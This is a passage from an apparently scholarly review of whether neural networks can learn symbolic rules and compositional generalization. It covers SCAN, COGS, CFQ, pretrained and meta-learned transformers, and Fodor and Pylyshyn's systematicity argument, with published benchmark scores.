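Marcus had expected that successful networks would implement operations on variables. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found something of this kind in Llama3-70B, an open language model. Attention heads in its early layers turn tokens into abstract variables, such as A and B, according to how the tokens relate to one another. Heads in the middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern, and heads in later layers look up the token that variable stands for. Yang and colleagues suggest that reasoning in neural networks depends on the emergence of such symbolic mechanisms.

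This is close to Marcus's 2001 list. According to *Relations between Variables*, a system that extends rules freely must distinguish variables from their instances, represent relations between variables, attach an instance to a variable, apply operations to any instance, and learn the relations from examples. The mechanism in Llama3-70B appears to do most of this. It is doubtful that it can apply operations to every instance, given the trouble with undertrained tokens and with copying over long distances.

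So both sides can claim the success of transformers, as they could with the encoder-decoder that learned the past tense. This raises the same worry as Pinker and Prince's critique, that no result could count against the critics. Marcus saw this danger in 1998, pointing out that some symbolic description will always fit a network because a symbolic program can simulate any network. He therefore proposed checking whether a network and a reasonable symbolic model make the same predictions and whether their intermediate states correspond.

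With that standard, parts of Marcus's view can be tested. Transformers are at best approximate implementations, because they do not copy equally well at any distance and on any token, as an exact copy instruction would. Their intermediate states match a symbolic model more closely, since swapping the internal code for ABA with the code for ABB changes the answer as such a model would predict. A network that extended rules to words in new roles as freely as people do, but showed no such match, would count against Marcus. The evidence from Li and Webb's small networks somewhat favors his view. With 100 words and fixed roles, networks that could solve the task in the usual roles failed when the roles were reversed.

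The evidence is less favorable to Marcus's further claim that the machinery for symbols must be innate. Li and Webb's networks learned their abstract codes through training, which adds to the evidence from Geiger and colleagues. Marcus could answer that shared weights and attention are innate machinery. But the designers of those features did not take them from a theory of variables, and the network without attention learned the task too. If using the same code for a word in different positions is enough to count as innate symbolic machinery, the claim is much weaker than it was in 1998.

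He made a more specific prediction in 2012, which the Nautilus essay repeats, that deep learning was "likely to face challenges in acquiring abstract ideas like 'sibling' or 'identical to'". This fairly described the difficulty of learning "identical to", since networks need far more examples than people do, but it has not held up as a limit on what networks can learn.

### A theory of the mind or an engineering product

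The two sides also disagreed about what a network's success is supposed to explain. In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, Guest and Martin (2025) distinguish two ways of using networks to study the mind, one from before about 2010 and one from after. Classical connectionists built models to explore what their ideas implied, and asked whether connectionist principles could produce humanlike behavior. They held that even a model that fitted the data well might not be the true explanation. Modern connectionists tend to treat prediction as the goal, so for them understanding a phenomenon mainly means being able to predict the data. Guest and Martin distinguish both approaches from using networks purely as engineering tools.

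The 1998 argument targeted classical connectionism, whereas OpenAI built GPT-2 to produce text. GPT-2's success can show that a network trained on text can do something critics thought required built-in rules. This answers the classical question about what connectionist principles can produce, but it does not show that people do it the same way. Good prose alone does not meet the modern standard, which would require detailed comparisons with human behavior, including the mistakes people make, or with brain activity.

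The same distinction limits what Marcus could conclude from GPT-2's common-sense errors. An error that no person would make is evidence against GPT-2 as a model of the mind. It is much weaker evidence about what engineers can get a transformer to do, because they can change the data, the network's size and the training method until the error disappears.

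## SCAN, a test that networks failed in 2018

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a test of new combinations of familiar words. Marcus's 1998 argument made no prediction about such combinations. A person who learns a made-up verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni tested whether the recurrent networks then used for machine translation could do the same.

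### The task and the first scores

In SCAN, a network reads a command in simple English and writes out the actions that carry it out:

| Command | Correct output |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| look thrice after jump | JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK |

SCAN has 13 input words and six actions. A few rules, such as "X twice" meaning X X and "X after Y" meaning Y X, determine the correct actions for all 20,910 possible commands, so a learner that found the rules could carry out any of them.

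Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of the encoder-decoder, the design that Kirov and Cotterell used for the past tense, with five random starting points each. They divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways, known as splits. The scores are those of the best variant on each split:

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80%, chosen at random | The other 20% | 99.8% |
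| Length | All 16,990 that need up to 22 actions | All 3,920 that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| Jump | "Jump" alone, and all commands without "jump" | All longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |
| Turn left | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | All longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |

The random split was easy even with little data. A network trained on 4% of the commands, about 840, got about 93% of the rest right. But most commands join two shorter ones with "and" or "after", and even when the training set held only 2% of the commands, both halves of every such test command had appeared in training.

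On the jump split, "jump" made up about a tenth of all training presentations, so the network did not fail because the word was unfamiliar. It had learned the word as an isolated case. Its internal representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" was not close to any other. "Turn left" was much easier, probably because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", whereas JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump" alone.

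Even when networks succeeded on "turn left", they did not seem to be following rules. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

Lake and Baroni called the high scores on the random and "turn left" splits "an important positive result". They wrote that the networks "fail spectacularly" on the other two, and that models at the time lacked "the ability to extract systematic rules from the training data". They suggested several remedies, including training a network on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) examines the limits of that approach.

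The experiment covered 180 variants and was good evidence about recurrent encoder-decoders trained on these data. In their closing discussion, Lake and Baroni went further and described the ability as "still beyond the grasp of state-of-the-art neural networks". They had weaker evidence for this broader claim. They also ran a small translation experiment, in which a network learned "I am daxy" and then translated only one of eight similar sentences correctly, but that network was recurrent too. They left convolutional networks for later work and did not test transformers.

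### What the hard splits measured

A network can fail on "jump twice" and still be consistent with its training data. Baroni later conceded that, since "jump" occurred only alone, a learner could reasonably conclude that it is used differently from the other verbs. Marcus's copying experiment had the same ambiguity. In both cases the training data fit two rules, and the failure shows which one the network tends to learn. That matters for a model of the mind, because people tend to choose the other rule, but the failure leaves open whether the network could learn that rule from clearer evidence.

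Lake and Baroni gave the network clearer evidence of how to use "jump" by adding a few longer commands with the word to the training set. With eight of these commands, the score on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. They took this as a sign that the network generalizes powerfully but gradually, whereas a learner with a true rule would need no such examples.

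According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Lake and Baroni criticized their own first findings in a follow-up with a colleague. They added splits in which every test word had already appeared in combination with other words during training. In the hardest split, which Berent and Marcus cited, "around" and "right" never appeared together in training, and recurrent networks failed this split too.

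The length split has a different flaw. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that a phrase such as "walk around left thrice" needs 24 actions by itself, so no phrase of that form can occur in training. About 80% of the test commands contain one. A network therefore has to produce longer outputs than in training and combine "around" with "thrice" for the first time, and a low score does not show which of these it failed to do.

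### Other architectures and more verbs

*CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) tried the convolutional networks that Lake and Baroni had put off. Two years later Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, added transformers. None of the networks in their comparison had any training besides SCAN:

| Network | Jump | Around right |
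|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Convolutional | 69.2% | 56.7% |
| Transformer | 3.4% | 97.6% |
| Modified transformer | 43.0% | 92.6% |

The ordinary transformer almost solved one split and failed the other, while the convolutional network did moderately well on both. The networks therefore rank in a different order on each split, which suggests that SCAN does not measure a single ability to combine words. The modified transformer has two features taken from convolutional networks. It learns how much weight to give a word according to its distance, and it can reduce the output of its attention. Both features are general-purpose and contain no rule for "twice" or "jump". The scores come from the settings that did best on the test itself, so they show what such networks can learn rather than what a typical one will.

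Lake and Baroni had suggested that the missing ability might help explain why networks need so much data. Chaabouni and colleagues found partial support for this in machine translation. A modified transformer did no better than the ordinary one on a standard German–English task, but it scored up to 13.1% higher when translating between English and Nepali or Sinhala, where training data was scarce.

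Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) tried a simpler remedy that left the architecture unchanged. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, they noted that SCAN has only three other verbs from which a network can learn how verbs behave. They added verbs such as "swim" and "clap", which followed the same rules, and removed other examples so that the training set did not grow. "Jump" still appeared only by itself, and the test stayed the same. As the number of verbs increased, both recurrent networks and transformers went from near-zero to near-perfect scores. When the training set had 100 verbs in combinations and another ten, including "jump", only by themselves, the best transformer got 94.5% of the new combinations right.

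These networks learned everything from the experimenters' own data, so the test combinations were certainly new to them, and they had no built-in operations on symbols. Their results refute the claim that no conventional network can learn to use a verb in combinations when the verb appears only by itself in training. The results also explain much of the first failure. With more verbs in training, the internal code for "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs, so the network could treat it as one of them. With only three verbs as examples, a network can easily learn each one separately.

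A second experiment identified the difficulty more precisely. Patel and colleagues changed the meaning of "jump" so that the correct action was WALK, which the network had often produced in combinations. A transformer then did almost perfectly on the original split. The obstacle had been an output that had never occurred next to any other, not the new input word. This resembles Marcus's output independence, since every longer command in the original training set trained the network not to write JUMP. But in the experiment with extra verbs, the networks succeeded even though that problem remained.

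The remedy failed when most of the added verbs occurred in only one combination each, and larger networks tended to do worse because they memorized the small training set. In another experiment, a transformer learned first from 50 verbs and then from the original SCAN data. It generalized very poorly if all its weights could change during the second stage, but almost perfectly if only the codes for words and actions could change. So a network can learn the right rules and then lose them through further training.

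### Stopping too early

In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) asked whether ordinary transformers had failed such tests because of how researchers trained them. They used five tests, including SCAN and two successors.

COGS, the source of the "hedgehog" example, requires a network to translate English sentences into logical formulas that state who did what to whom. According to *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022), it has 24,155 training sentences and 21,000 test sentences, 1,000 for each of 21 kinds of generalization. Three of the 21 involve new sentence structures, such as deeper nesting, and the rest involve familiar words in new roles, such as "hedgehog" as an object. CFQ requires a network to turn questions, such as "Who directed Elysium?", into database queries. In its hardest splits, individual words and rules are about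 equally common in training and test, but their combinations are as different as possible.

The transformer in *COGS* (2020) scored 35% on new combinations. It was trained with early stopping, a standard practice in which researchers set aside some validation data, check the network on it at intervals during training, and stop when the result no longer improves. This prevents the network from memorizing its training set. But the validation sentences for COGS were of the same kind as the training sentences, and any reasonable network soon gets nearly all of those right. Training therefore ended while the score on new combinations was still rising. In some runs, that score was less than half of what it would eventually have reached.

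Csordás and colleagues raised the score from 35% to 65% just by switching off early stopping in the original program. Further adjustments, including a different scale for the numbers that represent words and positions, brought it to 81%. The original setup was also unstable, since changing its random seed from 1 to 2 produced a score of 2.5%. All the versions did equally well on validation data that resembled the training data, so a researcher could not have used that data to pick the best one.

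This is direct evidence about *q*, the chance that a network from a capable class fails anyway. The same architecture with the same training sentences could score 2.5%, 35% or 81%, and the first published result was far from the best. If a reader in 2020 had assumed that a competent team would already have found most of what transformers could do on the test, they would have set *q* much too low.

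Csordás and colleagues recommended separate validation data made of new combinations, which most of these tests lacked. Without it, they had to examine the test set to find out what had gone wrong, and choosing settings that way can inflate a score. They also warned against relying on loss, the usual measure of error, which depends partly on how confident a network is in each answer. On COGS and CFQ, the loss on new combinations rose even as the network got more answers right, because it grew more confident in its remaining mistakes. Stopping training when the loss was lowest would again have meant stopping too soon.

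Csordás and colleagues worked on SCAN's length split. An ordinary transformer of the time coded each word's absolute position, such as "23rd", and learned to stop at positions where training examples had ended. They coded the distance between words instead. With training limited to the original 22 actions, this raised the score from about 0% to only 20%. When they raised the limit to 26 actions, which admitted phrases like "walk around left thrice", one version scored 100% on all the longer commands. The old position codes gave no more than 30% under the same conditions. The original failure thus had two causes. Networks had difficulty with length, which better position codes fixed, and the training examples lacked a kind of phrase that some test commands contained. The 20% score is about what a network would get if it solved every command without that kind of phrase and none with it.

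Better training did not rescue everything. On the hardest CFQ splits, the average moved only from 19% to 20%.

### Networks that already knew some language

The networks described so far started from random weights. Another way to raise the scores is to take a model pretrained on a large body of text and train it further on the test's own examples, which is called fine-tuning. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, compared pretrained models with identical networks trained from scratch. The pretrained models included T5, a mostly English model with three billion parameters, and a translation model with 74 million parameters trained only on German and French.

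| Test | T5 from scratch | T5 pretrained | German–French from scratch | German–French pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, jump | 0.0% | 96.1% | 2.9% | 62.7% |
| SCAN, turn left | 8.4% | 94.5% | 95.2% | 83.5% |
| SCAN, around right | 0.0% | 37.0% | 33.1% | 45.0% |
| SCAN, length | 0.6% | 8.3% | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| COGS | 15.5% | 84.1% | 62.7% | 83.4% |

The most striking change is on the jump split, from 0% to 96.1%. But the two experiments held out different things, so this does not simply overturn the 2018 result. For a network trained only on SCAN, "jump twice" is a new combination, and the network has to infer what kind of word "jump" is from one isolated example. T5 still had to learn SCAN's notation, but it had already been trained on an enormous amount of English from the web, in which "jump" occurs in many phrases and behaves like other verbs.

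One check is to use words that cannot have appeared in a model's pretraining data. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that when such words replaced familiar ones, the scores of pretrained models dropped sharply, while networks trained from scratch did as well as before. Part of the drop may reflect a general difficulty with reading strange words rather than with combining them. Even so, the original scores overstated how well pretrained models handle truly new combinations.

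But prior exposure to English phrases cannot be the whole explanation, because the German–French model had never trained on English and still went from 2.9% to 62.7% on "jump". It must have learned something more general in pretraining, perhaps to treat words as members of classes. Orhan found that not all pretraining data had this effect, since models pretrained on protein sequences stayed near 0% on the jump split and did worse on COGS than networks trained from scratch.

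The comparison with T5 also exaggerates the benefit of pretraining, because a network with three billion parameters learns SCAN poorly from scratch. Without pretraining, it averaged about 3% over seven splits, compared with 59% for the small translation network. Pretraining lowered the small network's score on "turn left", and no model in the study, pretrained or not, scored above 15% on the length split.

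Pretraining counts as cheating if a researcher wants to know whether a network can infer a rule from a small, controlled set of examples. But it is part of what the researcher is testing if the aim is to find out whether a network that knows a language can use that knowledge in a new task, as an English-speaking adult does when taking the test.

### Breaking a command into steps

A year later Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got 99.7% on the length split without any training on SCAN. They used in-context learning with code-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Eight examples in the prompt show how to break a long command into shorter ones, so that "look around right thrice and walk" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". Another 14 examples show how to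 translate commands into actions. The model first splits the command, then translates the pieces in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt.

This is a much easier test of new combinations than the original. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translations to cover the meaning of every kind of SCAN command, and one of them is "jump left", so "jump" no longer occurs only by itself. An example from the first stage includes "around right thrice", the kind of phrase missing from the original training set. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) notes that SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules, which is why such a short prompt can cover it. The model could also write "LOOK" * 2 for two looks, and a separate script expanded the shorthand, so the model's outputs stayed short.

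The comparison with other prompts is more informative than the score. With the same 14 translations, worked out step by step, but without the first stage, the same model got only 16.2%. Both prompts contained the rules and the shorthand, but in the higher-scoring prompt the researchers also supplied a procedure for applying the rules to long commands. The 16.2% was therefore a poor measure of the model's competence, though the higher score does not show that the model would have found the procedure on its own. An earlier model in the same family reached only 60.7% with the procedure. The best model made 13 errors, which included treating "after" as "and" and repeating an action 9 times instead of 12.

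### The same tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still finds the length split hard for models that have to write the whole answer at once. In May 2026 *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* reported results for two open language models from 2024, Llama-3.1 with eight billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 with seven billion. After ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to each training command and a program rewards the better ones. They tried two reward schemes, and the table gives the higher score:

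| Test | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, with rewards | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 23.4% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, turn left | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| CFQ, hardest splits | 81.1% | 83.9% | 78.7% | 80.8% |

The rewards helped most on the length split, but mainly by making the model choose better among answers it could already produce. When the researchers gave the model ten tries and counted it as correct if any try was right, fine-tuning alone reached 23.8%, and no version with rewards exceeded 24.4%.

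On the "turn left" split, both language models did worse than the best recurrent network of 2018, which scored 90.3%. A larger model with more knowledge of English is evidently not better at every split. Both models are also much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so their scores don't show what those systems cannot do.

Scores on CFQ have changed the most. Small transformers trained from scratch scored about 20% on its hardest splits, and the two pretrained models score about 80%. The usual caution applies to this gain, because the pretrained models were trained on a great deal of English, probably including many questions about films and their directors.

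COGS scores, by contrast, have hardly changed since 2021. A small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained T5, Llama and Qwen all score between 81% and 84%. The three kinds of new sentence structure make up a seventh of the test, so a network that got only the rest right would score 86%. Scores just below that suggest that networks can now mostly handle words in new roles but still fail on most new structures.

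Some of the remaining failures may be due to flaws in the test. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argued in *ReCOGS* that details of the formulas with no bearing on a sentence's meaning had shaped the scores. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) examined one COGS task on which no current model made any progress. They concluded that the training data left the intended answer ambiguous or even contradicted it. In their view, pretraining can resolve the ambiguity without invalidating the task as a test of new combinations. This is an exception to the worry about prior exposure, since knowledge of English may only help the model identify which of several possible rules the test's designers intended.

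The scores of networks trained only on SCAN still depend heavily on the setup. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, reached 47.8% on "jump" by first rewriting the commands as templates with slots for words. The same method reached only about 20% on "around right", a split on which Chaabouni and colleagues had reached 97.6% with an ordinary transformer. In January 2026 An and Du, in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, trained small transformers from scratch on SCAN-like commands to rule out exposure during pretraining. Adding layers made little difference to how well the networks handled new combinations, but the share of combinations covered in training had a threshold effect. This fits the evidence from extra verbs that the choice of training examples can matter more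 than the size of the network.

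## Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument and the network said to answer it

Lake and Baroni, who designed SCAN, suggested in 2018 that networks might learn to combine words if they practised on many related tasks. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they tried this with invented languages and said they had answered one of the best-known objections to neural networks as models of the mind. The philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn had raised that objection in 1988 in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which appeared in the same volume of the journal *Cognition* as Pinker and Prince's critique of the past-tense network. Other researchers then found tasks that the new network failed, and concluded that the objection still stands. The 1988 argument demanded more than a high score on a test, and whether either conclusion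 follows depends on what it demanded.

### The 1988 argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that can both infer A from "A and B". One is a network with a node for "A and B", a node for A, and a connection that lets the "A and B" node switch on the A node. The label "A and B" contains the letter A, but the node has no parts, and the network would run the same way with any other labels. The other machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P separately. The expression "A and B" on the tape contains the expression "A", and the machine works by extracting it. The same operation gets C from "C and D", whereas the network would need more nodes and another connection. Fodor and Pylyshyn called theories that model the mind on the tape machine "classical".

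An older argument for classical theories was that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists doubted that human abilities are unlimited, so Fodor and Pylyshyn looked for a premise that was harder to deny. A tourist who memorizes a phrase book can know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers do not have gaps like this. The argument built on that observation runs as follows:

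1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the same holds for countless other pairs of thoughts.
2. These links are too regular to be an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain them.
3. If both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, a mind that can form one has everything it needs to form the other.
4. If each thought is a node without parts, a mind could have one and lack the other.
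5. Connectionist theories recognize no relation between nodes except that one can excite or inhibit another.
6. The mind, as psychology describes it, is therefore not a connectionist network.

Splitting a thought into features does not automatically explain systematicity. In one scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed, the thought that John loves the girl consists of features such as "John as the one who loves" and "the girl as the one loved". "John as the one who loves" is no more related to "John as the one loved" than to "has a handle", so a network could easily have a feature for John in one role but not the other.

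Fodor and Pylyshyn called a mind with such gaps "punctate" and expected to find none, even among animals. They thought it would be strange if an animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They presented no experiments on this point and wrote that they were "prepared to bet" on it.

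Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why systematic minds are the rule. They did not deny that a network could behave systematically, and they were happy to treat networks as a theory of the hardware on which a classical mind runs. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the difference between producing systematic behavior and explaining why it is the rule with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store these as a list, which may even be the most efficient method. But if every speaker knows all four sentences, the list does not explain why, because a list could just as well have three entries.

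*Systematicity redux* spells out the dilemma this creates for connectionists. Their theory is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, and it is no alternative to the classical theory if it explains systematicity by building a classical system out of units.

### Replies to the argument

Some connectionists declined the challenge because they thought the supposed regularities were spurious, according to *Connectionism and the language of thought*. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky took the challenge seriously and tried to give networks representations with parts. His method, the tensor product, combines a list of numbers for an item with another list for its role.

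Suppose a network represents John as (1, 2), Mary as (3, 1), the role of lover as (1, 1) and the role of loved one as (1, −1). To put John in the role of lover, the network multiplies each of John's numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives (1, 1, 2, 2). Mary as the loved one becomes (3, −3, 1, −1). Adding the two lists gives (4, −2, 3, 1), which stands for "John loves Mary". No single number in this list stands for John, but the network can still recover him. The first pair averages 1 and the second pair averages 2, so the lover is (1, 2), or John. The same steps with the names exchanged give (4, 2, 3, −1), "Mary loves John". A network that can form one thought this way can therefore form the other.

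This undermines the premise that networks cannot have representations with parts. It less clearly escapes the dilemma, because Smolensky chose the roles and the multiplication himself, so a critic can say he built a classical system in an unusual code. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several other networks people had offered as answers by then, and finds it generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

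Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, also pointed to networks with structured representations. They accepted that connectionism is a theory of how the brain implements thought, but denied that psychologists can therefore ignore it. Suppose someone proposed that people add two numbers by repeatedly subtracting 1 from one number and adding it to the other. Adding a million to a million would then take a million steps, yet most people can do it in under a second. Connectionists estimated that the brain has time for only about 100 successive steps in a second, and the proposal would be wrong even if the true limit were a hundred times higher. So facts about the brain can rule out a psychological theory even if it gives all the right answers. This is a good reason for psychologists to study networks, but it does not explain why there are no punctate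 minds.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that classical theories do not explain systematicity on their own. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his argument. A programmer could give a classical machine symbols for John, Mary and loving, and have it write "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John". The meanings of its expressions would depend on the meanings of their parts, but the machine would still not be systematic. To exclude such programs, a classical theorist has to add an assumption, just as a connectionist has to assume suitable wiring.

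Aizawa compared these additions to one in ancient astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who placed the Earth at the center, had to add the assumption that these two planets' main circles stay in line with the Sun. Copernicus didn't need this assumption, because in his system both planets orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does. Aizawa thought that neither classical nor connectionist theories explain systematicity the way Copernicus explained the planets' positions.

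Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that classical systems are at least systematic by default. A grammar in which any name can fill any slot is simpler than one that allows only certain names in certain slots, so a restriction would need a special reason. This is plausible, but it changes the argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that systematicity *must* follow from classical assumptions. If the question is instead which theory makes systematic minds more likely, connectionists can appeal to anything that tends to make networks systematic, including the way they learn.

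Eponon and colleagues conclude more from Aizawa's argument than it supports. They regard current AI systems' failures to recombine familiar parts as a constraint of the architecture, and prompting techniques and additional training as patches. But a system may still acquire an ability that its architecture does not guarantee, and Aizawa's argument applies equally to the classical machines that critics of networks prefer.

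*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) argues that a training method would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn if it *reliably* produced networks that combine parts correctly. A single such network would not be enough, because Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that someone could build one.

### Learning thousands of small languages

Lake and Baroni call their training method meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. In ordinary training, a network learns one task from many examples. In MLC, every training episode contains a new miniature language, which the network has to work out from a few examples. A simplified episode might look like this:

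| | Command | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Study example | dax | red |
| Study example | fep | blue |
| Study example | kiki | green |
| Study example | dax blicket | red red red |
| Study example | fep blicket | blue blue blue |
| Query | kiki blicket | ? |

"Kiki" appears in the study examples only by itself, as "jump" did in the hardest SCAN test. To answer "green green green", the network has to infer what "blicket" does and apply it to "kiki". In another episode, "blicket" might be a color and "dax" might reverse the order of its neighbors.

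The real languages have four color words and three function words. The function words repeat or rearrange what stands next to them. A program generates the rules at random within limits. Each function word takes one or two arguments and has a fixed position, and its rule refers to those arguments two to eight times in total. Commands and answers are at most eight items long.

Each episode has 14 study examples and ten queries. The network is an ordinary transformer with three encoder layers and three decoder layers. It receives each query together with all the study examples in one string. Training on 100,000 episodes adjusts its weights until it gives the right answers, and also teaches it to reproduce the study examples. The weights then stay fixed, so the network must learn each test language in context, much as a language model picks up a task from its prompt.

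Lake and Baroni also gave the task to people, who had had no such practice. Each test language had its own words for the same three functions, "after", "thrice" and "surround". ("Red surround blue" means red blue red.) Because people make mistakes, such as translating a command word by word or misapplying a rule, Lake and Baroni trained several versions of the network. They trained the "algebraic" version only to give correct answers. For another version, they replaced a fifth of the query answers in training with typical human mistakes. The version that performed best overall was also trained on people's answers to a more open-ended task.

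Lake and Baroni described the algebraic version as perfectly systematic, while GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 58% on their task. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, report that networks trained this way matched the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models did. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that in-context learning can reproduce how people generalized in a recent study, which ordinary training fails to do, and that large language models can reproduce it too.

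Lake and Baroni concluded from their results that they had "successfully" addressed the 1988 challenge. They had good evidence that practice can make an ordinary network, with no built-in operations on symbols, much better at using new combinations. But the same kind of generator produced both the training and test languages, so the network could have scored well either by inferring and applying rules in general or by becoming skilled at filling new words into a limited set of familiar patterns. Later researchers tried to determine which explanation was right.

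### New queries and new rules

Goodale and Mascarenhas took the released algebraic network and kept the study examples from Lake and Baroni's test. They generated 100 new queries at random and tested the network on each one under every possible assignment of the words and colors. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment and 25 under none. For the remaining 24, its success depended on the assignment.

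Goodale and Mascarenhas examined queries of the form "blue surround red after red thrice", where the word for red had appeared only by itself in the study examples. The correct answer is red red red blue red blue. The network gave it for 46% of the 4,320 assignments, although in the same languages it could handle "red surround red after red thrice". In another 24% of cases, its answer would be right if one grouped the words differently, so a lenient count is 70%. Lake suggested to them that the fixed order of the study examples might be responsible. When they shuffled the examples, the strict score rose to 64% and the lenient one to 86%. In the original order, the network was right 62% of the time when the isolated word meant green but only 16% when it meant yellow, though nothing in the task makes yellow harder.

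Goodale and Mascarenhas then replaced "thrice" with rules that produced other numbers of copies. The network could learn rules for two to eight copies, the range it was trained on, but did worse as the number rose. It could not learn to produce one copy or nine, and could not reproduce the answers to such commands even when the study examples included them.

A rule that produces one copy is the identity function, on which Marcus's networks had failed in 1998, and the cause looks similar. Function words in training never produced fewer than two items, and no answer exceeded eight, so the network seems to have learned these limits along with the rules, just as Marcus's network learned to end every string in 0. Lake and Baroni had expected MLC to work only for test episodes like those in training. The failures at one and nine copies fit that expectation, but another result fits it less well.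 Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, and it could not reliably learn a rule for four copies, despite practice with shorter and longer ones.

Woydt and colleagues had already questioned how new the test languages were. Lake and Baroni's validation set contains 200 languages. In 179 of them, the three function words have a combination of meanings that had already occurred in training, though possibly assigned to different words. Even on this set, the network's success rates on its three worst languages were only 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst one, the only study example with the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice", and the network kept treating "twice" as "thrice".

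### Correct parts and a wrong whole

Several members of that group joined Hannah Willkomm in a larger set of tests, released in November 2026 as *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They trained a new copy of the transformer and a recurrent network with an added memory, and also tested three of Lake and Baroni's own networks. They distinguish three levels of evidence. The weakest is a high score on a standard test. Continued success when the experimenter varies the rules and commands is stronger. The strongest would be finding the grammar in the network's internal activity, which they did not attempt.

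Their new networks did well on the standard test, but their scores fell as commands grew longer, even within the trained limit of eight words:

| Queries | Transformer | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Two-word commands | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Eight-word commands | 64.5% | 10.5% |

The standard test doesn't show this decline because most of its queries are easy. With nine-word commands, just past the limit, the transformer's score fell to 16.3%. When the correct answer was longer than eight colors and the researchers supplied the first eight, both networks assigned a probability of at least 98% to the answer ending there.

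Willkomm and colleagues next tested which new rules the networks could learn from study examples. They took 19 long rules that had never appeared with a certain type of function word in training, although both were familiar. The transformer got 95% of these right, almost as many as for pairings it had seen in training. It did far worse when the researchers changed something that had been constant in training, such as the position of the function word or the number of arguments it takes. On several such changes, both networks scored between 13% and 45%, although the study examples demonstrated the new rules just as often. In another test, the examples implied that "dax" meant "blue yellow". Color words had always meant a single color in training, and neither network ever produced both colors when asked for "dax" alone.

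These failures all involve something outside the training range, so Lake and Baroni's stated condition covers them. Another experiment is harder to excuse. Willkomm and colleagues used one function word, *f*, that swaps what stands on either side of it, and another, *g*, that leaves the order alone. Both are ordinary rules from training, and the study examples showed each word alone and the two together. Consider a command of the form

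red *f* blue *g* green *f* yellow.

When *f* comes before *g* in the language's list of rules, *g* is applied first, as multiplication is applied before addition in arithmetic. "Blue *g* green" gives blue green, and the two swaps then reverse the order of the words on either side of it, which gives yellow blue green red.

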